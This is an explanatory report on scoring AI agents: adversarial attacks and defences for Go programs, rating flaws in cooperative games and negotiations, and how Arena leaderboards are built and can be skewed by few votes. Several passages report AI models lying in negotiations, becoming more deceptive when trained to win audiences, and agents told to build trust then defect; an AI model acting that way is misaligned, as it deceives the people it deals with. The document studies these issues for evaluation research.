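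In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, training new attackers against each. The first was the developers' own defence, with over twice as much of the special training. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to resist. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was the cause of the weakness.

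| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't take one back because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attackers captured rings. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the usual network design causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an agent that only plays itself has little reason to explore strategies it doesn't use.

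The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in the series. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had won 97% at 4,096 against an undefended KataGo. A win rate is therefore incomplete without the amount of search.

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of robustness that take such differences into account. They are whether an opponent can make the agent commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid, how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker, and how well more computation per move protects the agent. None of the defended programs passed the first test. On the second, the attacker with the 81% win rate was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. On the third, an attacker trained with 26% of its opponent's computing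 power won 42% of its games even when the opponent searched 65,536 positions per move.

Defending against a single frozen attacker took little computing power, so a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The evaluator should freeze the defended agent first, then train a new attacker against it, and publish the attacker's win rate together with its training budget and the agent's search settings. A low win rate would then support the claim that an attack on that budget failed, though a better method might still succeed. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more defensive training, attacks would require too much computing power to be practical. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

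## Scoring agents that can gain by cooperating

In poker and Go, whatever one side wins, the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players can also create value for each other. Two negotiators may find a contract that suits them both, or they may fail to agree and leave with nothing, but Elo and TrueSkill can't record the difference between these two outcomes.

### How a rating discards the joint gain

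In an Elo update, the two players' scores must add up to 1. To rate a negotiation, an evaluator therefore has to turn the payoffs into a win, a draw or a loss, usually by checking who got more. Game Arena reduces its bargaining matches to wins and losses this way. Suppose A and B could agree on a deal that pays them 10 each or one that pays them 30 each. Both deals count as draws, so tripling both players' earnings has no effect on either rating.

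Harming a rival can raise an agent's Elo rating. Suppose A can accept a deal that pays A 100 and B 110, or wreck it, which leaves A with 10 and B with nothing. Accepting counts as a loss for A because B earns more, and wrecking the deal counts as a win. If the two have equal ratings and K is 32, A loses 16 rating points by accepting and gains 16 by wrecking the deal. Wrecking the deal therefore leaves A's rating 32 points higher than accepting would, even though A earns 90 less.

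TrueSkill has the same defect because it uses only the order of finish. All the agents may be able to gain in the underlying game, but the contest for rating points is zero-sum or close to it.

### A defector at the top of the table

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors.

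Suppose four programs play a round robin with 200 rounds per match. Three play Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The fourth always defects. When two Tit for Tat players meet, they cooperate in every round and score 600 points each. Against the defector, Tit for Tat loses the first round 5 to 0, and then both defect for the remaining 199 rounds. The defector wins the match 204 to 199.

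| Program | Match results | Elo rating afterwards | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 3 wins | 1,546 | 612 |
| Each Tit for Tat | 2 draws, 1 loss | About 1,485 | 1,399 |

(All four start at 1,500 with K = 32, and the defector plays its matches first.)

The defector ranks first despite scoring less than half as many points as any other agent. Because it wins every match, repeating the tournament would only increase its lead, and a Bradley-Terry fit would put it infinitely far ahead.

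If the fourth program also played Tit for Tat, each of the four would collect 1,800 points. If all four always defected, each would collect 600. Every match in both pools would be a draw, so all the ratings would stay at 1,500.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod avoided this problem in two computer tournaments he ran around 1980. He invited specialists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, and he ranked the entries by their total points across all matches. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. It never defects first, so it can't outscore its opponent in any match, but it won overall by scoring fairly well with nearly every other entry.

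A ranking by total points still depends on who enters. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second. A team can also enter programs that collude. In a 2004 revival of the contest, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that could recognise one another by their opening moves. Most of them then gave up points so that a few could score heavily, and the team took the top three places.

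### Counting only the top score

The three-player prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES* uses the same payoffs over five rounds. In each round the players exchange messages, and then each decides separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. At the end, the player with the most points gets a reward of +1 and the others get −1. Players who tie for the lead all get +1.

Adding a third player can change who wins. A constant defector facing two Tit for Tat players scores 18 points, while they score 19 each because they also cooperate with each other. This result depends on the number of rounds and on when the player defects. In a four-round game, the constant defector would win 16 to 15. A player who cooperates for four rounds and defects only in the fifth would beat the same two opponents 34 to 27.

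The reward also doesn't show how many points anyone earned. Each player gets +1 whether all three always cooperate and finish with 30 points each or all three always defect and finish with 10. The organisers report cumulative reward alongside TrueSkill, but in this game it equals wins minus losses, so it depends on how often an agent plays. An agent that wins 60% of 200 games ends on +40, ahead of one that wins 80% of 50 games and ends on +30.

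The win rates suggest that complete cooperation was rare. In the division for small models, the five ranked agents' records work out to 302 wins in 302 games. If the organisers recorded ties as their rules describe, nearly every game had a single winner, whereas complete cooperation would have produced three winners per game. The best agent, from the team In2AI, won 191 of its 195 games.

Researchers could work out the actual points from the published records of each player's choices. They would have to be careful about counting cooperation, though, because the software replaced every invalid choice with "cooperate", including those caused by formatting mistakes.

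An agent can also climb a ranking because other agents fail. In Secret Mafia, the game of hidden killers, the highest-rated small agent made an error in four of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129 of them. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking in that game mainly reflects surviving other agents' failures.

### Whether ranking makes agents less cooperative

A misleading score can cause someone to choose the wrong agent. It might also make agents less cooperative if developers select agents by rating, tell them about the ranking or train them on it.

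Suppose a developer repeatedly replaces one of the lowest-rated programs in the four-player example with a copy of the highest-rated one. The group's total falls from 4,809 points to 3,212, then to 2,409, and finally to 2,400 when all four programs always defect. If the developer instead replaced the program with the fewest points with a copy of the one with the most, the defector would be replaced first and the total would rise to 7,200.

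Some evidence suggests that people behave differently when they compare themselves with others. Axelrod told students playing the prisoner's dilemma to collect as many points as possible, without caring whether they beat the other player. They compared scores anyway, and he thought this envy led them to defect, though this was a classroom observation without a control group. In a 2010 experiment, the economists Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm paid people to prepare letters and envelopes. When the best worker got a bonus and workers assessed one another's output, they marked their rivals down. They also produced less than people paid by the piece, apparently because they expected their rivals to mark them down too.

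Evidence about language models is less direct. Batu El and James Zou reported in 2025 that models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users became more deceptive as they became more successful. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But these models competed for an audience's approval and could not cooperate with their rivals.

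One team in the MindGames contest, RLGaming, instructed its GPT-5 agents to build trust in the prisoner's dilemma and then defect. This shows that developers will write such instructions for a competition, but ranking may not be the reason, because defecting against Tit for Tat in the last round also earns more points (34 instead of 30). The team's smaller fine-tuned agents drifted towards constant defection, but their training data included programs that defected by design. They were not rewarded for it in the contest either, winning only five of 257 games.

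In another indirect comparison, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models negotiate in scenarios adapted from business school courses, and a language model judged whether the negotiators lied. Some models lied far more when price was the only issue, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied in 6.4% of cases when there were several issues to trade and in 46.8% when there was only price. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 23.3% and 50.4%. But claims about costs and rival offers are also harder to check when only price is negotiated, and Zhu and colleagues favour that explanation.

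A direct test would have the same model play the same games with different instructions about scoring. One group of agents would be told that only their own points counted, another that the evaluator would rank them against their co-players, and a third nothing about scoring. A second experiment could train copies of the model on either points or wins. In both experiments, researchers would compare how often the agents cooperated and how many points all the players collected.

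### Own payoff against a fixed population

The simplest alternative to a rating is to keep the payoff itself. If B is a fixed population of co-players, an agent π scores

U(π) = average of u(π, c) over co-players c drawn from B,

where u(π, c) is the agent's own payoff. This is a fixed-standard score, and a gain that the agent shares with its co-players raises it.

The score's weakness is that it counts value taken from others as value created. Against a program that always cooperates, a constant defector earns 1,000 points over 200 rounds and Tit for Tat earns 600. If unconditional cooperators make up just under half of the population and Tit for Tat players the rest, the two agents score the same. If unconditional cooperators make up 60%, the defector averages 682 points and Tit for Tat 600, but their co-players average 80 points with the defector and 600 with Tit for Tat. An evaluator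 should report both the agent's average and its co-players' average, as with Melting Pot's tested agents and background players.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference whose organisers tried to make each agent's own payoff a measure of cooperation by choosing the situations carefully. The 25 teams all had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed on the code around it, such as its memory and planning steps. Their agents acted in text simulations of five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants playing small games on a reality show.

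Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios with different settings and co-players. As in Melting Pot, copies of the tested agent formed the majority in some scenarios (resident mode), and the tested agent was in the minority in others (visitor mode).

Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for others too. They therefore didn't have to compare one player's welfare with another's, which economists and philosophers have long found difficult. But the score then depends on the designers' judgement about which behaviour is cooperative and whether it benefits the agent. A language model assigned the payoffs, so its errors would also affect the scores.

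The researchers rescaled each score using the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in that scenario. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this scale doesn't change when a new agent is added. The average score was 0.426 out of 1, although agents approached 0.9 in one scenario. Several participants said their agents had done much better during practice, which suggests some agents had become too specialised.

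The organisers had these scores but ranked agents mainly by Elo, because randomised settings made the raw scores hard to compare. This use of Elo is less harmful than rating the players within a match against each other, because in the first stage contestants played among the organisers' background players and couldn't raise their own ratings by hurting a rival in the same game. The Elo ranking also closely matched the ranking by average score.

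The organisers then had the five highest-rated agents and a baseline called the rational agent play among themselves. The table compares the two stages and includes three of the voting methods the organisers applied to the first-stage results.

| Agent | First-stage Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1,588 (1st) | 1st | 1st | Tied 1st | 1,433 (6th) |
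| fluffyagent | 1,577 (2nd) | 5th | 4th | 3rd | 1,538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1,566 (3rd) | 2nd | 6th | Tied 1st | 1,476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1,564 (4th) | 4th | Tied 2nd | 8th | 1,561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1,562 (5th) | 6th | 5th | 5th | 1,533 (3rd) |
| rational_agent | 1,477 (16th) | Tied 15th | Tied 14th | 14th | 1,459 (5th) |

SSCT_super_agent was third by Elo but sixth by Copeland, so the results don't support Smith and colleagues' statement that the same three agents ranked highest under every method. All three voting methods kept the leader, in2ai_megamind, in first place, but it came last in the final, behind a baseline that it had led by 111 points. Changing the co-players made far more difference than changing the formula. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the differences between ratings are small and the tables give no uncertainty for them.

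### Share of the attainable joint payoff

An evaluator can also measure how much of the available value a group manages to create. If u_i is player i's payoff, d_i is what that player gets without cooperation, and M is the highest total the group could reach, the score is

J = (sum of u_i − sum of d_i) / (M − sum of d_i).

In a 200-round prisoner's dilemma, two constant defectors get 400 points in total and two cooperators get 1,200, the maximum. These totals are set as 0% and 100%. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate in every round, so they score 100%. Tit for Tat and a constant defector get 403 points between them, which is a score of 0.4%.

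Zhu and colleagues use this idea for negotiations. A negotiator's surplus is the value of the deal to it minus what it could get by walking away. The pie is the sum of the two surpluses. Efficiency is the pie divided by the largest possible pie, and a negotiator's share is its surplus divided by the pie.

Their leaderboard, however, is based on the share alone. It predicts player i's share against player j as

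1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = θ_i − θ_j + adjustments for who speaks first and for the roles,

and θ is the negotiator's skill. This is a Bradley-Terry model for percentages instead of wins, so taking 90% of the pie counts for more than taking 51%. But the two shares always add up to 100%, so the contest is still zero-sum. Suppose the largest possible pie is 100. A negotiator who takes 55 from a pie of 100 has a share of 55%. One who takes 42 from a pie of 60 has a share of 70% and gets more credit, despite earning less and leaving the other side with 18 instead of 45.

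A failed negotiation leaves nothing to divide, so the share is undefined. Leaving failures out would favour negotiators who walk away from anything except a very good split. Interpreting a share therefore requires knowing the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal. Zhu and colleagues report this proportion for every model, and it ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

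They measured efficiency separately by having each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. Some models also played with added software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. Students in a business school negotiation course provided a comparison.

| Negotiators | Average efficiency | With added software |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
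| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the added software, Claude Opus 4.5 created significantly less joint value than the students did. Yet it was among the leading models when different models competed for shares in negotiations over several issues. The scenarios differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows why a ranking by share can't replace a measure of joint gains. Playing against a copy also has a limitation, because two copies may understand each other better than either would understand a different agent.

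Larger shares can also accompany worse behavior. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference. Those with better reputations than their opponents took less, by about 1.8 points. These are associations, so they don't prove that lying won the larger shares.

#### When payoffs cannot be added

A joint score requires the evaluator to add different players' payoffs. This is reasonable when the payoffs are all in dollars or the game's designer has put them on a common scale, but arbitrary when each payoff measures only how strongly one player prefers one outcome to another.

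Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to player A and 2 to player B, and another is worth 5 to each. The totals are 12 and 10, so the first looks better. Multiplying all of B's numbers by three doesn't change B's preferences, but the totals become 16 and 20, so the second looks better. Setting each player's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would remove this dependence on units, but it assumes that everyone's best outcome matters equally. Where this assumption is doubtful, the evaluator can report the players' payoffs separately and call one result better only if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off.

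#### Free-riding in shared calendars

A joint score also doesn't show which members did the work. If three members of a group contribute and the fourth does nothing, all four get the same score. Scoring each member only on the resources it uses ignores its effect on the others, so a member can look efficient by making them use more.

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, deal with both problems in a test of scheduling assistants. Five language-model agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots and must arrange five meetings, each with three participants. They send messages, decide which existing commitments to move, and enter the new meeting in their calendars separately. Moving a commitment has a cost. A program that can see every calendar calculates the cheapest possible schedule, and the basic score for an agent is

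excess cost = the larger of 0 and (actual cost − cost in the cheapest schedule).

Suppose the lowest-cost schedule costs each of three participants 1. One agent refuses to move anything, so the actual costs are 0, 3 and 3. The agent that refused has an excess cost of zero, while the other two have 2 each. Zou and colleagues therefore also measure how far each agent's burden differs from the group's average. Each burden is the actual cost minus 1, so the burdens are −1, 2 and 2, and their average is 1. The agent that refused is 2 away from the average, and the others are each 1 away. This measure ignores direction, so an agent that volunteered for extra work could get the same poor score as one that avoided its share, and the signed figures are needed to tell them apart.

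An agent that schedules no meetings has no costs, so missed meetings need a separate penalty. For each missed meeting, Zou and colleagues add the difference between the agent's costs in the highest-cost and lowest-cost complete schedules. They then divide the agent's total, including its excess cost, by its number of meetings. For example, if an agent has three meetings, an excess cost of 1, and one missed meeting with a penalty of 4, its adjusted cost is (1 + 4) / 3, or about 1.67 per meeting.

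The agents also have a reason to say little, because their users' calendars are private. The researchers estimate the leakage from how much each agent's beliefs about the others' calendars move towards the truth. These are four of the results for calendars in which some commitments cost more to move than others:

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Difference from average burden | Privacy leakage |
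|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.913 | 12.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.964 | 15.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.376 | 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.627 | 3.49 |

(Lower is better in the last three columns, and the excess cost covers only scheduled meetings.)

DeepSeek revealed more than three times as much private information as GPT-5.4 Mini but scheduled more meetings at a much lower cost. Zou and colleagues suggest that agents that keep quiet can deprive others of the information they need to share the burden fairly. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception because it leaked the least and had the lowest cost, although it missed nearly a quarter of its meetings. Combining these results into a single rating would require deciding how many meetings or moved appointments privacy is worth, and users may disagree about that.

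The benchmark has a public leaderboard with ratings, but its raw measures can also be used to compare agents with ordinary scheduling methods. In one method, each program sends all its costs to the meeting's organiser, who chooses the slot with the lowest cost. In another, programs reveal only whether a proposed slot is possible. These methods show what can be achieved with high and low disclosure, and their costs and leakage remain valid reference points when new language models join.

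### Gain over a baseline in the same seat

A third method replaces the tested agent with a baseline and keeps everything else the same. If c is the group of co-players and b is the baseline, the agent's own gain and the group's gain are

own gain = u(π, c) − u(b, c)

group gain = W(π, c) − W(b, c),

where W is the total payoff of everyone in the game, including the tested agent. In the four-player tournament, three seats belong to Tit for Tat players, and the constant defector can serve as the baseline for the fourth.

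| Fourth player | Own points | Other three players' points | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1,800 | 5,400 | 7,200 |
| Constant defector | 612 | 4,197 | 4,809 |
| Gain from using Tit for Tat | 1,188 | 1,203 | 2,391 |

About half of the benefit goes to the other players. Reporting the agent's own gain separately from its effect on the others distinguishes an agent that creates value from one that only takes it. It also exposes a free-rider, which gains while everyone else loses. Calculating the agent's own gain requires only its own payoffs, so the evaluator doesn't have to compare different people's preferences.

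How good an agent looks depends heavily on the baseline, since almost any agent looks good compared with one that never cooperates. Smith and colleagues used their rational agent as a baseline, and only five of the contestants did significantly better. Most did about as well or significantly worse.

The group gain can also misstate how much each player contributed. Suppose a contract worth 100 takes effect only if two agents both sign it, and the baseline never signs. Replacing either agent with the baseline loses the 100, so each agent gets credit for 100 and the credits total twice the value created. If one signature were enough, replacing either agent would lose nothing, so both would get zero credit.

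The choice of co-players matters here too. In a group with three Tit for Tat players, an agent that always cooperates earns 1,800 points and the others earn 5,400 in total, exactly as they would with a fourth Tit for Tat player. The two agents' results differ only when a co-player is exploitative. Against a constant defector, Tit for Tat earns 199 points and the defector earns 204, while the unconditional cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns 1,000. The evaluator therefore needs some co-players that are worth cooperating with and some that are not, as the Concordia organisers had in their held-out scenarios.

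## Reading ratings from public arena leaderboards

The best-known public ratings of language models come from Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company called LMArena, now renamed Arena. At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the main text leaderboard with 1,527.5 points, according to a copy kept by LLM Reference (2026).

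### From votes to a score

A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks a winner or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings. Arena also discards some votes, such as those on prompts that ask a model to identify itself.

The site originally used online Elo updates. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the change to a Bradley-Terry fit, which gave more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals. The fit counts a tie as half a win for each side. Arena then multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which it describes as "purely cosmetic".

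Some pairs of models meet far more often than others. Since July 2025, Arena has given each battle a weight that falls as its pairing becomes more common, so that frequent pairings don't dominate the fit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that this widened the confidence intervals.

The top of the text leaderboard in February 2026, as copied in Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), shows how to read those intervals:

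| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1,505 ± 10 | 3,679 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 9 | 4,427 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,486 ± 4 | 35,513 | 3 |

The standard-error formula given earlier gives intervals of about ±11 points for 3,679 votes and ±4 for 35,513, so the published intervals are about as wide as sampling error alone would make them. They don't account for errors in the rating model or changes in who votes.

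The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena defines a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. The intervals of the two Claude entries overlap, so either could be first. Gemini's upper limit of 1,490 is below both Claude entries' lower limits, so it is third.

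This rule is cautious. If two models are 15 points apart and each has an interval of ±10, their intervals overlap, even though the difference is about twice its standard error.

### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 the site introduced style control, which LMSYS (2024) describes as a way to separate style from substance. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. Each term uses the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts. If one answer has 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other has 200, the length term is 400 / 800, or 0.5, before the software rescales it.

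The style-control fit estimates how much each feature helps an answer win. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Arena published in 2024. The coefficient for a length advantage of one standard deviation was 0.249, which is worth about 43 Elo points (173.7 × 0.249). The other three features were worth between 3 and 5 points each. Style control has been the default view since May 2025.

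Huang and colleagues used the same method in a study where ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people then voted in blind comparisons. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Without style control, NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 21 points (1,182 to 1,161). With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

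The adjusted score estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This comparison isn't always fairer. A longer answer may contain something useful that the other left out, and the adjustment doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. People who use a model also get its answers at their real length. Both the adjusted and unadjusted scores are worth checking, and a lead that appears in only one of them depends on how much weight the reader gives to style.

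### Which model fixes the scale

According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, Arena anchors its ratings to mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, an open-weight model from Mistral, which it holds at 1,114 points every time it calculates the leaderboard. Readers can recognise the anchor in a full table because its interval has zero width. For example, a copy of one leaderboard at AITNT News (2025) shows Mixtral at 1,114 ± 0.0.

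LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open-source rating software, includes an example that rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124. The example has no anchor, so that rating can't be compared with Mixtral's 1,114.

Arena's changelog records no change of anchor and no shift of the whole scale from its start in July 2025 up to late October 2026, but it doesn't name the anchor. Readers comparing scores from two dates can look up Mixtral's score in both tables.

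Earlier ratings require more care to interpret. In Arena's full published leaderboard history, the average score of the top five text models rises from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Mistral released Mixtral only in December 2023, so it can't have anchored the first tables when they appeared. The rise is still good evidence that voters prefer newer models to older ones, because a chain of battles connects them, but its exact size is less certain.

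### Why an unchanged model can lose points

Suppose Mixtral's rating is fixed at 1,114 and voters prefer another model to it 80% of the time. That model is then rated 241 points higher, at 1,355. A year later, the site's visitors ask harder questions, on which the model's advantage is smaller, and it wins 76% of the time. Its rating falls to 1,314, although its answers to any given question haven't changed. If voters had instead turned against Mixtral's style, Mixtral would have stayed at 1,114 and the other models' ratings would have risen.

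The mix of questions on Arena changes over time. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena, these battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also introduced two biases, one in favour of the answer on the left and one in favour of models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias when fitting the scores. It warned that scores might shift slightly as it added votes from the previous months.

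Other changes to the data or the formula can move a score. Arena has limited the influence of repeated prompts, removed voters with anomalous voting patterns, and redefined its coding category, applying the new definition to old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

New opponents can also lower a rating, as with GPT-5.5 on Game Arena, if the results don't fit a single scale. A fall in a published rating is therefore no evidence that a model got worse. Testing that would require giving the model the same prompts on both dates and having the same judges compare the answers without knowing the date of each.

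A company can also change the model behind a name. LMSYS originally combined the votes for all versions of GPT-4. Arena reports that when LMSYS separated them in 2023, the March version (gpt-4-0314) was rated 1,201 and the June version (gpt-4-0613) 1,152. This difference did reflect a change in the model, and it was visible only because the two versions had separate entries.

### Private variants, shares of data and removed models

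The most detailed criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh and colleagues published in April 2025. They found that a few companies could test many variants of a model anonymously before release and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues simulated the effect by drawing variants' scores from a bell curve and keeping the highest, testing ten variants raised the expected published score by about 100 points.

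LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the size of this gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrived.

The two figures describe different situations. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance in the voting can't produce that much variation. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, the standard error is about 5 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then average 11 to 12 points above its true rating, which is close to LMArena's estimate.

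A gain of 100 points therefore requires real differences in how much voters like the variants. Fresh votes would remove an 11-point gain due to luck, as a separate rating match does in self-play, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's voters liked best. It isn't known whether real variants differ by as much as the simulation assumed. The complaint about fairness doesn't depend on the answer, because a company that tests 27 variants has a better chance of finding a popular one than a company that tests one.

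Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on such data, and in one experiment, adding it more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses Arena prompts and a language model as the judge. Human votes might not have shifted as much.

LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. This figure doesn't settle the complaint, which is about open models' share of the data.

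The third finding was that 205 of 243 public models had stopped or nearly stopped appearing in battles, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were removed more often than proprietary ones. Removing a model also affects the ratings of others, because comparisons between them may depend on its old results, which come from an earlier mix of prompts.

Arena has since changed several of these practices. In September 2025, models with higher or more uncertain scores still had a greater chance of appearing (LMArena, 2025). Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance, and Arena promises to publish a list of retired models. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants privately.

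The policy also claims that reweighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. As with any pool, this is true only if the results fit the Bradley-Terry model.

### How few votes can change first place

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, asked how many votes someone would have to change to alter a ranking. They used 57,477 votes on 64 models from Arena, estimated each vote's influence on the fitted ratings, and changed the most influential ones first. Reversing three votes put a different model in first place, as did deleting five or adding nine.

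Three votes can overturn only a very small lead. A model in this data had about 1,800 votes on average. Against equal opponents, reversing one vote moves its rating by about 0.4 points, or by 0.8 points relative to a rival if the vote was between the two. The top two models were therefore probably within a few points of each other. A rating based on 1,800 votes has an interval of about ±16, so anyone who read the intervals would already have treated first place as a tie.

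Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the higher-ranked one without their intervals overlapping. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average, though still under 5% of the votes in several of their seven datasets. Random changes hardly affected the overall order.

The result matters more as a warning about manipulation. An attacker who can recognise the anonymous models needs few votes to decide a close race, and a company may gain a lot of publicity from ranking first instead of second.

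### Comparing a new version with the old one

A developer with a new version usually wants to know whether people prefer it to the last one. The difference between the two ratings gives a biased answer, according to Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024, and added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry model:

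log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's strength − B's strength).

For unrelated models k is 1. A higher value means that votes are more one-sided than the ratings predict. Leaving out ties, Bakshi and colleagues got these estimates:

| Pair | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

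For example, results against shared opponents implied that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would beat the 8-billion-parameter one in 60.3% of votes, excluding ties. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

A likely reason is that near-copies behave alike in most ways. When two very different models answer, a vote partly reflects the voter's taste in tone or layout, which adds noise. Between two versions of one model, the vote depends on the few details that differ, so the better version wins more consistently. Related models also tie more often, in 43% to 44% of votes versus 35% for unrelated models.

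A 50-point lead between unrelated models predicts 57% of the votes. Between two versions, it acts like a lead of about 69 points, so the better version should win about 60% of the votes that aren't ties. The error also runs the other way. If a new version beats the old one in 60% of such votes, the developer might expect to gain 70 points on the leaderboard, but dividing by 1.37 gives only about 51. (Copies in a pool of games distort ratings differently, by changing how much each opponent counts.)

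The estimate for versions depends on how the fit handles ties. It falls to 1.19 when ties count as half wins, which is Arena's own rule. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24 with ties left out, though its interval reached down to about 1. The correction barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters for the odds between related models. The best evidence on those odds is the direct battles between the two versions, with ties reported separately.

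### When developers improve only what raises the rating

A rating also influences which models developers build next. Suppose 80% of a site's prompts are about coding and 20% are about poetry, and a model wins half its comparisons on each. Its developer has time for one of two projects. One would raise the model's win rate on coding prompts to 60%, and the other would raise its win rate on poetry prompts to 70%. The coding project would raise the overall win rate to 58%, which adds 56 rating points, and the poetry project would raise it to 54%, which adds 28. The developer picks coding, although the poetry project would have improved the win rate on its own prompts by twice as much.

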